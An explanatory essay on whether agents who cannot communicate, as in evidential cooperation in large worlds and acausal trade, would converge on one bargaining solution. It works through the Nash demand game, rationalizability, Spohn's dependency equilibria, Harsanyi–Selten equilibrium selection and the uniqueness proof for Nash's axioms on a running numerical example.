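# Is there one bargaining solution that agents who cannot negotiate would all choose?

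## What would it mean for a bargaining solution to be canonical?

A bargaining problem arises when two agents can both gain by cooperating and there is more than one way to divide the gain. A buyer and a seller face one whenever the buyer would pay more for a house than the least the seller would accept. They usually negotiate a price and then sign a contract that a court will enforce. The mathematician John Nash founded the formal theory of bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

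Some agents could gain from cooperating but can never communicate. Suppose A and B live so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. Each cares about what happens everywhere, including where the other lives. Each also has resources that would do a lot for the other's goals but little for its own, so both would do better if each spent some of them on the other's goals. But they have to decide separately how much to spend, and their decisions have to be compatible.

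A bargaining solution is canonical if all sufficiently capable agents would reach it by reasoning alone. A and B could each work out such a solution and act on it. Without one, even capable agents may carry out their halves of different deals.

### Cooperation without contact

Nothing A does for B can cause B to return the favour. The usual argument for helping anyway starts from games between people who think alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by answering D. But everyone gets $38 if all twenty answer C, and only $5 if all answer D. According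 to the letter, Hofstadter picked the twenty because they reason in similar ways. A participant who believes this should expect the others to answer as she does, which gives her a reason to answer C. Hofstadter calls cooperating on this basis superrationality.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reason is a good one. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its act, so D is the better choice. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its act is evidence for, so C can be better.

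Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, applies the same reasoning on a cosmic scale. Treutlein (2023) sets out the argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe is probably very large or infinite, with vast numbers of civilisations that cannot reach each other. Some of their members reason much as humans do, so a human's decision is evidence about theirs. Their goals differ from human goals, and pursuing any one goal in any one place may bring diminishing returns. Everyone can then gain if each agent pursues a mixture of everyone's goals.

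Acausal trade is a broader idea. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They might do this by reading the other's source code or simulating it, so they need not resemble each other. ECL relies on similarity instead. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an explainer from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes an agent's own decision as already serving as its prediction of what similar agents will decide, and treats this as an important difference. Treutlein sees no principled line between the two, because an agent in ECL must predict what a similar but not identical reasoner will do while that reasoner is trying to predict the agent. But he thinks humans might manage ECL, whereas acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

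Either kind of cooperation may be rare. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions plausibly correlate far more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not. That would leave few partners worth trading with, so the question of how to divide the gains would seldom arise.

Unlike the buyer and the seller, A and B cannot make or refuse offers or sign anything. They also cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, as the LessWrong entry points out. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, calls these games "cooperative" because the two individuals can discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan. A and B can do neither, so applying his theory to them may seem odd. Treutlein grants that ECL involves no explicit bargaining but still models it as a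 bargaining problem, mainly because the cooperators have to arrive at some compromise, and bargaining theorists have studied which one.

Superrationality does not determine which compromise to choose. In Hofstadter's game everyone is in the same position, so the players only have to decide whether to cooperate. Oesterheld contrasts this with three players who own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them and differ in how much they like each flavour. Infinitely many ways of redistributing the cake would leave all three better off than if each kept what they had, so a player may be certain that the others think as she does and still not know how much vanilla to expect in return for a slice of strawberry.

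### Utilities, feasible outcomes and solutions

Bargaining theorists describe each outcome A and B could choose by two numbers, A's utility and B's utility. An agent's utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. It gives any gamble the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Nash imagines a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. The utility of that gamble is halfway between the utilities of the two cars.

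These conditions don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A utility of 4 for A therefore does not yet represent the same amount of anything as a utility of 4 for B.

The feasible set is the set of all utility pairs that the two agents can reach together. Treutlein gives a small example of how such a set arises. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either agent's goals. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her goals. Bob has diminishing returns, and each agent who spends z units on his goals adds √(2z) to his utility. If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If Alice instead moves one unit to Bob's goals and Bob moves two units to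 hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.9. Many other transfers would also leave both better off.

Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is bounded, includes its edges, and is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. They assume convexity because agents can agree on lotteries. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives the example of a couple who want to spend Sunday in different places and toss a coin, so that each gets the average of two payoffs. A and B have no coin that both can see. They don't need one if each agent's utility is the sum of one term for what happens in A's region and another for what happens in B's, since each agent can then toss a private coin and average its own contribution.

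The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the agents get without a deal. It is the only point in the set that either agent can bring about alone, by refusing. We assume that A and B both know where it is, although real agents may dispute this too.

Now take a particular problem. Agent A gets x and agent B gets y, where

x + 2y ≤ 12, y ≤ 4, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0,

and without a deal the agents get (0, 0).

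On a graph with A's utility along the bottom and B's up the side, the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4). A does best at (12, 0), where B gets no more than it would without a deal. B gets its maximum of 4 anywhere along the top edge, from (0, 4) to (4, 4). From (4, 4) the boundary slopes down to (12, 0), and along this slope A loses two units for each unit B gains.

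An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change can make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The point (2, 2) is not Pareto optimal, because (4, 4) is feasible and better for both. Neither is (0, 4), since moving right along the top edge helps A without hurting B. The Pareto optimal points are those on the sloping edge, including its ends. They have the form (12 − 2y, y), with y between 0 and 4. There are infinitely many, including (10, 1), (8, 2) and (5, 3.5). Requiring that neither agent end up worse off than without a deal removes none of them. A and B rank these points in opposite orders, so they cannot choose among them by looking for one that is better for both.

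The numbers in the example depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling the numbers that describe B's preferences changes the constraints to x + y ≤ 12 and y ≤ 8 and moves the corner from (4, 4) to (4, 8), but the agents, their options and their preferences stay the same. Choosing (4, 4) because both agents gain equally there therefore requires a further reason to treat one unit of A's utility as equal to one unit of B's.

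A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from any feasible set, given any disagreement point, so it covers every bargaining problem, including the one above. Theorists define it this broadly because most of the principles they want to test compare problems, for instance by specifying how the outcome should change if some options disappear. If A and B will only ever face one problem together, they don't need a common rule. They only need to pick the same point in that problem, and two rules can do that even if they pick different points in others.

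The formalism also discards information. Kıbrıs observes that two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, however different they are physically. Agents trying to guess each other's choice might have used some of the discarded detail.

### Three strengths of "canonical"

Nash assumed two highly rational individuals, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. By a solution he meant the amount of satisfaction each should expect to get. "Should expect" can be a forecast or a recommendation, and Kıbrıs finds both readings among theorists. Some take a bargaining solution to describe how negotiations come out, while others take it as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give. Since A and B cannot negotiate and have no arbitrator, each needs a conclusion that it can reach alone and trust the other to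 reach too. There are three quite different reasons why each might have one.

The most ambitious claim is that rationality requires a particular division. An agent that chose any other would be making a mistake comparable to preferring P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. To test this claim, we can assume only that each agent meets the conditions every rational agent must meet, such as having coherent preferences and maximizing expected utility, and knows that the other meets them too. If two points on the line from (12, 0) to (4, 4) are both compatible with these assumptions, the claim is false.

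A weaker standard would allow premises that go beyond rationality, provided that every capable agent would accept them. In bargaining theory, an axiom is a property that a bargaining solution may or may not have, such as always choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome. A uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one solution satisfies a given list of axioms. Nash proved the best-known theorem of this kind, for the solution that maximises the product of the two agents' gains. Someone still has to show that every capable agent would accept all the axioms, and no proof from the axioms can show that. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that exactly one solution satisfies a different set of four axioms, and it is not Nash's. Kıbrıs adds that an axiom may suit one application and not another.

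A proof that only one solution satisfies certain axioms does not show that every rational agent must choose it. *Acausal trade naturally results in the Nash bargaining solution* (King, 2023) proves that only the Nash solution meets two criteria for a satisfactory trade, which King finds natural. The result depends on those criteria, and not just on the nature of the trade, as the title may suggest. An agent with other criteria could accept the proof and choose a different division.

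Finally, a division may be canonical only in the sense that it is the most likely guess. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point, or focal point: people who cannot communicate choose it because each expects the others to. In an example from Oesterheld, again after Hofstadter, twenty people each decide whether to send a telegram. If exactly five do, those five receive a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. With nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. Suppose instead that each person's letter has a different number from 1 to 20 printed on the back. If they all settle on the same five numbers before looking, and the people with those numbers send telegrams, they are certain to succeed. Most people would probably choose the numbers 1 to 5, even though all 15,504 possible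 sets would work equally well and neither rationality nor any principle of fairness favours that one.

Treutlein makes this more modest kind of case for bargaining solutions. He thinks that if humans adopt a simple solution with plausible axioms, similar agents elsewhere will plausibly do the same, and that others are more likely to find the solutions economists have already found. He describes the argument as a judgement of psychological plausibility, without a supporting game-theoretic analysis. Evidence for or against it would have to concern what the relevant agents expect of each other.

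A division may also be the most likely guess by only a small margin, and that may not be enough reason to choose it. Suppose A believes that B will act on (5, 3.5) with probability 40% and on (10, 1) with probability 35%, that its own choice does not affect these chances, and that a mismatch leaves both agents with nothing. Choosing (5, 3.5) is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to A, and choosing (10, 1) is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, so A does better with the less likely division. A would choose (5, 3.5) only if it thought that division more than twice as likely as (10, 1). The people with the telegrams do not have this difficulty, because before they look at their numbers, none of them has a reason to prefer one set of five to another.

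Establishing one of these claims does not always establish the others. If rationality requires a division, and each agent knows that the other is rational and can work it out, then that division is also the one to expect. But a division can be the one to expect without being rationally required, as the numbered letters show. Every capable agent might accept some axiom about equal treatment because of their shared history, and an agent that rejected it would be unusual but not irrational. A and B could even accept the same axioms and still fail to choose the same division, if each wrongly believes that the other accepts different axioms.

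Agreement about whether to cooperate should not count as evidence for any of the three. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (Nguyen et al., 2024) argues that distant agents will decide about ECL in much the way humans do, because reasoning across the universe should converge to some extent. It holds that agents should tend to find the one objectively correct way to reason if it exists, and that if it does not, successful agents should still come to resemble each other in reasoning effectively. Even if A and B both came to favour cooperation by either route, A could still act on (10, 1) while B acts on (5, 3.5).

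## Can rationality alone single out one division?

We can test the claim that rationality requires a particular division by assuming only that A and B are rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Game theorists have a simple game for this test.

### The demand game

In the Nash demand game, each agent names the utility it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, each agent gets what it demanded. If not, both get their disagreement utilities. In the example from the previous section, A can demand any x from 0 to 12, B can demand any y from 0 to 4, and the demands are feasible together when x + 2y ≤ 12.

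Suppose A expects B to demand 2. Then A does best by demanding 8, because if it asked for less it would get less, and if it asked for more the demands would clash and it would get nothing. Likewise, if B expects A to demand 8, B does best by demanding 2. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so (8, 2) is one. The same argument works for any demand y by B between 0 and 4, since A's best reply to y is 12 − 2y, and y is a best reply to 12 − 2y. Every Pareto-optimal division is therefore an equilibrium.

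The game also has equilibria in which the agents randomise, as Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* for the version in which two people split a pie. In our example, A might demand 8 or 10 with equal probability while B demands 1 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own strategy. Yet the demands clash a tenth of the time, and the average result is (8, 1), which is worse for B than (8, 2) and no better for A. Economists often use the pie-splitting game to justify an even split, but Rasmusen notes that they have to add that the even split is the symmetric equilibrium and a focal point.

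### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

In an equilibrium, each agent correctly expects what the other will do. Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee this. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed that it guarantees only that each agent will choose a rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other agent's strategy, provided that the belief allows only for strategies that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on without end. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, gives an equivalent procedure. It deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief, then deletes those that are not best replies to any belief about the remaining strategies, and continues until no more can be deleted.

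In the demand game, rationality rules out only demands below 4 by A. B can demand at most 4, so A is certain to get 4 by demanding 4 and has no reason to demand less. A might demand 10 because it expects B to demand 1, believing that B expects A to demand 10. B might demand 3.5 because it expects A to demand 5, believing that A expects B to demand 3.5. Both would then get nothing, even though each reasoned without error and believed the other to be rational.

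Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, argues that A cannot work out what B is likely to do if A knows only that both are rational. B's demand depends on B's beliefs about A, which depend on B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and so on without end, so A never finds a reason to start with 1 rather than 3.5. Sugden contrasts this with weather forecasting, where meteorologists may disagree about the chance of rain in ten days, but each can point to climate records, pressure readings and a theory of how they are related. A has nothing comparable if it knows only that B is rational. Sugden concludes that the usual assumption is incoherent in some games, because it requires each player to have probabilities for the other's choice but gives them no way to form those probabilities.

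A may know more about B, such as how agents like B evolved or what they tend to find obvious, but a division that A chose using that knowledge would not follow from rationality alone.

### Correlated choices

The demand game is more favorable to cooperation than A and B's real situation. In the game, A gets no deal if it demands too much. In reality, A benefits from whatever B spends on A's goals, even if A does nothing in return. Treutlein proves that if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all agents, and agents choose independently, then in every Nash equilibrium all agents serve only their own goals in their own region. This kind of reasoning therefore singles out the disagreement point.

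Evidential cooperation depends on the agents' choices being dependent. Correlated equilibrium, the usual equilibrium concept for dependent choices, doesn't help. It allows the agents' actions to be correlated, but it requires only that no agent could gain by changing its action while the other's behaviour stays the same, which leaves out what the change would indicate about the other agent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a concept that takes this evidence into account. Let p be a joint probability distribution over the actions of A and B. Conditional on taking action a, A's expected utility is

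EU(a) = Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b),

where the sum runs over B's possible actions b. The probability of b can differ from one action of A's to another, and this is how A's choice counts as evidence. A distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if every action that has positive probability under p gives the agent taking it at least as much conditional expected utility as any alternative.

The definition needs one refinement because probabilities conditional on an action are undefined if the agent is certain not to take it. To avoid this, Spohn considers a sequence of distributions that approaches p, each giving every action positive probability, and compares the conditional expected utilities in the limit.

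In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Let both cooperate with probability 1 − 1/r and both defect with probability 1/r. A player then expects 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. This remains true as r grows and the probability of defection approaches zero.

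Other games have many more dependency equilibria. Spohn proved that in two-player games, any outcome that leaves both players at least as well off as they would be in some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein generalises the theorem to any number of players, who may be uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Results like this are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

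To see how the proof works for A and B, suppose both agents almost certainly do their parts of (10, 1), and that if either does anything else, the other serves only its own goals. Conditional on doing its part, A expects about 10. Conditional on doing anything else, it expects at most 0, since that is the best it can do without B's help. B likewise expects about 1 if it does its part and at most 0 otherwise. So (10, 1) is a dependency equilibrium. The same proof works for (5, 3.5), and even for (2, 2), which is not Pareto optimal.

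Treutlein notes as a corollary that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, so evidential reasoners could consistently settle on it. But this gives them no reason to prefer it, because every other division that leaves neither agent worse off than without a deal is also a dependency equilibrium.

The theorem thus allows cooperation but does not determine its terms. Whether A should do its part of (10, 1) depends on what A believes that choice indicates about B. The definition takes these conditional beliefs as given and assumes that A and B share them. Treutlein considers the assumption of shared beliefs too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, could force a common belief.

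Under a stronger kind of correlation, each agent would expect the other to settle on whichever division it settles on. Two agents can't both expect this while regarding the division as open. If they did, A should choose (12, 0) and B should choose (4, 4), so at least one of them would be wrong. Spohn's definition excludes such cases. If A and B might match on either (10, 1) or (5, 3.5), then A expects 10 conditional on choosing the first and only 5 conditional on choosing the second, so choosing the second is not optimal for A. The agents need to expect a particular division already. Similar reasoners might do so because they find the same axioms appealing, but that would be a further fact about them.

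### The case for a unique answer

Many game theorists have nevertheless thought that a theory of rationality must give one answer for each game. Van Damme quotes an early version of the argument from Nash's doctoral thesis. Nash starts from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique". He adds that the players should be able to work out the prediction and use it, and that knowing it should not lead any of them to depart from it. A prediction that meets these conditions must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew it would do better by departing from it.

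In a game with many equilibria, the same principle implies that the theory must select one of them. Suppose the correct theory of rationality allowed A to demand either 8 or 5. B knows the theory, so it knows that A will make one of these demands, but whether B should demand 2 or 3.5 depends on how likely each is. If the theory assigns no probabilities, B has no rational basis for a choice the theory was supposed to cover, so the theory is incomplete. If it does assign them, B can usually work out its best demand, A can work out what B will demand, and A is no longer free to choose between 8 and 5.

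Further support for this view comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If A and B know the same things about their game and each other, they should then make the same predictions. It would also be strange if agents who could work out everything else about the game remained stuck on a question they both need to answer.

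Nash sought a unique answer for bargaining too. In the 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, he proposed deriving it either from axioms that leave a single possibility in each case or from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. In the 1953 version, he complained of the "troublesome nonuniqueness" of the demand game's equilibria, which he removed by making the players slightly unsure which demands were compatible.

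Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) is the most thorough attempt to find a unique answer for every game. It proposes criteria for choosing one equilibrium in any non-cooperative game. Harsanyi and Selten consider their theory to cover cooperative games as well, because theorists can remodel these as non-cooperative bargaining games. Van Damme traces the theory to three postulates: its recommendation must be unique, no player may have a reason to depart from that recommendation, and the theory must apply to any game whatever the context, so that only the game's mathematical structure matters.

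Two of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria compare equilibria directly. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. It risk-dominates another if it is safer when the players are unsure which of the two to expect. The two criteria can conflict in a game called the stag hunt. In van Damme's version, two players get 4 each if both take a risky action and 2 each if both take a safe one. If they differ, the one who took the risk gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both taking the risk is payoff-dominant, but both playing safe is risk-dominant, because a player should take the risk only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance.

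Risk dominance can help A and B choose between Pareto-optimal divisions, but payoff dominance cannot, since whatever is better for one is worse for the other. Suppose each must choose either (10, 1) or (5, 3.5), and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. In two-player games with two options each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of what each player would lose by departing from it alone. The products are 10 × 1 = 10 and 5 × 3.5 = 17.5, so (5, 3.5) is risk-dominant.

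Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance in general from the tracing procedure, which models how uncertain players could come to agree. Each player first imagines that the other knows which of the two equilibria is the solution. A would choose (5, 3.5) if it gave that division a probability above 2/3. B doesn't know A's probability, so it treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and concludes that A will choose (5, 3.5) with probability 1/3. B would choose (5, 3.5) if it gave that division a probability above 2/9, so by the same reasoning A concludes that B will choose it with probability 7/9. Given these expectations, (5, 3.5) is the better choice for both. If their initial plans had clashed, the procedure would have gradually shifted weight from the initial expectations to the plans until the plans formed an equilibrium.

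When the players can choose any agreement but get nothing unless they choose the same one, the theory selects the agreement with the largest product of payoffs, provided only one agreement has that product. Along the sloping edge in our example, the product is (12 − 2y)y, which is largest at y = 3, so the theory selects (6, 3), which is also the Nash solution. If the theory is right, A and B can coordinate on this division without negotiating.

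### Does the need for an answer show that one exists?

Two theories can each select a unique outcome and still disagree. Van Damme and Hans Carlsson derived a selection rule by assuming that players observe the payoffs with slight errors. Consider a stag hunt with n players, where the risky action pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always pays x. By Harsanyi and Selten's definition, the risky action is risk-dominant if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x. By Carlsson and van Damme's rule, a player should take the risky action if 1/n is greater than x. With two players the conditions are equivalent. With three players and x = 0.35, (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is about 0.42 and 1/n is about 0.33, so Harsanyi and Selten's definition favours the risky action and Carlsson and van Damme's rule favours the safe one.

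Harsanyi later changed the theory. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy and uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. He defines the solution as the most probable equilibrium, if there is only one. Van Damme reports that the new theory compares all the equilibria at once, instead of in pairs, to find the least risky, and does not use payoff dominance. In the two-player stag hunt above, a player who followed the 1988 book would take the risk, while one who looked only for the safer equilibrium would not. If these two met, the player who followed the book would get nothing. Harsanyi's revision shows that two able theorists who wanted a unique answer could agree on one and that one of them could later abandon part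 of the reasoning behind it, though it does not prove that the search must fail.

The 1988 theory leads to the Nash solution, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to van Damme, the wish for a solution with this product property guided Harsanyi and Selten as they developed the theory. The result depends, too, on how a theorist turns a bargaining problem into a game. Suppose two risk-neutral people are dividing a dollar, and one of them could take 36 cents instead of bargaining. The theory gives that person 60 cents. But if the person gets the 36 cents only when the two proposals fail to match, the product of the gains is largest when that person gets 68 cents.

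Sugden objects to the tracing procedure itself. He argues that neither Harsanyi nor others who proposed similar procedures have shown that a rational player must follow one. They also have to explain how the players arrive at the shared expectations the procedure starts from. In the example, each agent formed these expectations by treating all of the other agent's possible probabilities as equally likely. If A and B had instead both started out thinking that (10, 1) was 90% likely, the same procedure would have led them to (10, 1).

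Sugden's more basic criticism is that even if a game has only one equilibrium, it does not follow that rationality requires the players to choose it. If rationality requires a particular strategy of each player, and both know this, then the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. But rationality may not require any particular strategy. Sugden's example is a game of matching pennies whose only equilibrium has each player choosing heads with probability 1/3. A player who expects the other to do this is indifferent between heads, tails and every way of randomising between them. No belief could make choosing heads with probability 1/3 the only rational strategy.

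Aumann's premise doesn't show that rationality singles out one division. Sugden agrees that reason cannot require two people with the same information to draw different conclusions. But their information may not determine what to believe, and then reason doesn't require them to draw the same conclusion either. He calls it an "act of faith" to assume that there is always a uniquely rational belief without showing how to reach it, just like assuming that every game has a uniquely rational solution. Calling a theory incomplete because it allows both 8 and 5 therefore assumes what has to be shown, that rationality rules one of them out. If rationality does leave both open, a theory that chose between them would be adding a requirement that rationality doesn't impose.

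Van Damme also reports a result by Norde and colleagues on the conflict between selecting one equilibrium and a condition called consistency. Consistency requires that if some players have committed themselves to their parts of a solution, the rest of it is a solution for the remaining players, which seems reasonable. Norde and colleagues prove that, for any equilibrium of any game, there is a larger game whose only equilibrium includes that one. A theory that always gives an answer, and has single agents maximise their payoffs, must select the only equilibrium of the larger game. By consistency, it must then allow the original equilibrium in the smaller game. Since this holds for every equilibrium, the theory can't exclude any of them. A defender of selection could reject consistency on the ground that the extra players have not really committed themselves, but it is a substantial condition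 to give up for uniqueness.

On the usual assumptions, rationality would not single out a choice even if the players agreed on which outcome was best. In another of Sugden's games, two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. They win £10 each if both press red, £100 each if both press white, and nothing if they differ. Common knowledge of rationality gives neither player a reason to press white, though it seems obviously right, because each should press white only if the other will. Sugden suggests that rational advice might address the two players as a team. The best advice for the team is to press the white keys, and neither player has to predict the other's choice first.

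Reasoning as a team would keep A and B from the disagreement point, since both could do better, but it would not tell them which division to choose. In the key game, the team's aim is clear because both players want the same thing. Here, A prefers (10, 1) to (5, 3.5) and B prefers the reverse, so they would have to decide how much weight to give each member's utility before they could find the best division for the team. Both would gain from sharing a theory of rationality that picks one division, since any such theory would prevent a clash. But they would disagree about which theory to accept for the same reason that they disagree about the division.

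In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling drew a corresponding conclusion about ordinary negotiations. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, takes Schelling's core view to be that bargaining is fundamentally indeterminate, since nothing in economists' models of rational behaviour predicts which mutually beneficial bargain people will strike. Unlike A and B, negotiators can escape this indeterminacy by committing irrevocably to a demand and letting the other side know.

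The claim that rationality singles out one division is therefore false under the conditions it started from. A and B can have coherent preferences, maximise expected utility and know this about each other, and still act on (8, 2), or on (5, 3.5), or on incompatible demands. A defender of the claim can reply that these conditions describe only part of rationality, and that a fuller account would include principles for dividing gains. The arguments above don't rule this out. But those principles would then be what selects the division, and the defender would need to show why an agent that rejected them would be making a mistake.

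## Do the uniqueness theorems for the Nash solution settle the matter?

If rationality doesn't determine the division, some further principle has to. Nash's four axioms are the best-known candidates, and Nash proved in 1950 that exactly one bargaining solution satisfies all of them. Theorists have since reached the same solution by quite different arguments. If every capable agent would accept the axioms or one of these other arguments, A and B could each work out the Nash solution and act on it.

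### Nash's axioms

Suppose, as in the running example, that both agents get 0 without a deal. A bargaining solution f picks an outcome f(S) from each feasible set S.

Pareto optimality requires f(S) to be Pareto optimal. Nash's reason is that each person wants as much utility as possible from the final bargain.

Symmetry requires that if the feasible set S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f(S) gives both agents the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.

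Scale invariance requires that if f(S) = (x, y) and we change the units by multiplying all of A's utilities by a positive number k and all of B's by a positive number m, the solution for the new set must be (kx, my). Nash built this in from the start by treating the zero and unit of each utility function as arbitrary, so he did not list it as an axiom.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, if S lies inside T and f(T) belongs to S, then f(S) = f(T). Nash defends this by imagining two people who would agree on f(T) as a fair bargain if everything in T were available. They should then be willing to promise each other not to try for anything outside S, since they would not have chosen it anyway. After the promise, they can choose only from S, and f(T) is still the fair bargain.

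The only solution that satisfies all four axioms is the one that maximises the product of the agents' gains. In the running example this is (6, 3), which Harsanyi and Selten's theory also selects. The product there is 18, compared with 17.5 at (5, 3.5) and 16 at (8, 2). Doubling B's utilities would double each product and leave their order unchanged, so the choice of units makes no difference.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no other exchange of whole goods has a higher product. Bill's units can't be compared with Jack's, so these gains don't show that Bill got the better deal.

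A small transfer raises the product whenever one agent's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss, so the product is largest where no small transfer has that effect. At (10, 1), if A gives up 1% of its gain, or 0.1, B gets 0.05 more, which is 5% of B's gain, so the product rises. At (6, 3), if A gives up 1%, or 0.06, B gets 0.03 more, which is only 1% of B's gain, so the product does not rise.

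### The proof in the running example

We divide A's utilities by 6 and B's by 3, and call the results x′ and y′. The point (6, 3) becomes (1, 1). The constraint x + 2y ≤ 12 becomes x′ + y′ ≤ 2, and y ≤ 4 becomes y′ ≤ 4/3.

Without the cap on B's utility, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires the solution to give both agents the same amount. Pareto optimality requires it to lie on the edge where x′ + y′ = 2. Only (1, 1) meets both conditions.

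Putting the cap back removes the top of the triangle, where y′ is above 4/3. The point (1, 1) is still in the set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the solution for the smaller set. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is the corresponding point, (6, 3).

The proof works for any convex feasible set in which both agents can gain. We can change the units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have x′ + y′ greater than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point on the line between it and (1, 1) feasible, and the points on that line near (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set, a triangle here and a square in Nash's proof, whose solution is (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution of the smaller set.

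Rasmusen points out that two of the four axioms, Pareto optimality and symmetry, are enough to give an even split when two people with the same utility function divide a pie. The other two axioms extend that answer to asymmetric problems like A and B's.

That extension is a demanding assumption. A and B's actual problem is not symmetric, so the symmetry axiom does not apply to it directly. The axiom applies only to the triangle, a problem they never face, in which B could get 6 in the original units instead of 4. To reach (6, 3) by Nash's proof, A and B have to accept that what they would choose in the triangle determines what they should choose in their actual problem.

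Nash's argument for independence does not quite apply to these agents either, since it relies on a promise and they cannot make promises. A defender could argue instead that if A and B would each expect (1, 1) in the triangle, removing points that neither expected should make no difference. But it could make a difference if they expected (1, 1) because it is the midpoint of the triangle's sloping edge. With the cap in place, the midpoint of what remains of that edge is (4/3, 2/3), or (8, 2) in the original units. Agents looking for the midpoint would then switch to (8, 2) without making any obvious mistake. Kalai and Smorodinsky reject independence for a different reason, which is that they think each agent's best possible gain should count.

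Scale invariance is also open to objection. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, describe two risk-neutral people bargaining over a prize worth 1 euro to the first. The Nash solution divides the prize the same way whether it is worth 1 euro or 1,000 euros to the second. An agent who thinks that utilities have no common scale won't object to this, but one who thinks that they do, and that the larger stake should count for more, will reject the axiom.

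But attitudes to risk do affect the outcome. Suppose two people divide a dollar, and the first person's utility equals the amount they get, while the second's is the square root of the amount. If the second person gets m dollars, the product of their utilities is (1 − m)√m, which is largest when m is 1/3. The second person, who is more cautious, therefore gets 33 cents. This makes sense as a forecast of a negotiation in which the cautious person is more afraid of ending up with nothing. It is less clear why a cautious agent should get less when no one can press it to concede.

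### What remains without symmetry

Suppose A and B accept every axiom except symmetry, and that both must gain something. They must then use a weighted Nash solution, which maximises

x^α · y^(1−α)

for some number α between 0 and 1. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, trace this result to work by the economist Alvin Roth in 1979. The weight α measures how much A's proportional gains count compared with B's. With α = 1/2 the rule is the ordinary Nash solution.

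In the running example, a weight of α gives x = 12α and y = 6(1 − α), as long as y stays below its cap of 4. For example, α = 5/6 gives (10, 1), α = 2/3 gives (8, 2), and α = 5/12 gives (5, 3.5). Any weight of 1/3 or less gives (4, 4). Every Pareto-optimal division that benefits both agents is the weighted Nash solution for some α.

Without symmetry, then, the remaining axioms allow every division that A and B were trying to choose among. They only connect the choice in one problem to the choices in others. Agents who choose (8, 2) here must also use the weight 2/3 in every other problem, but this does not constrain agents who face only one problem.

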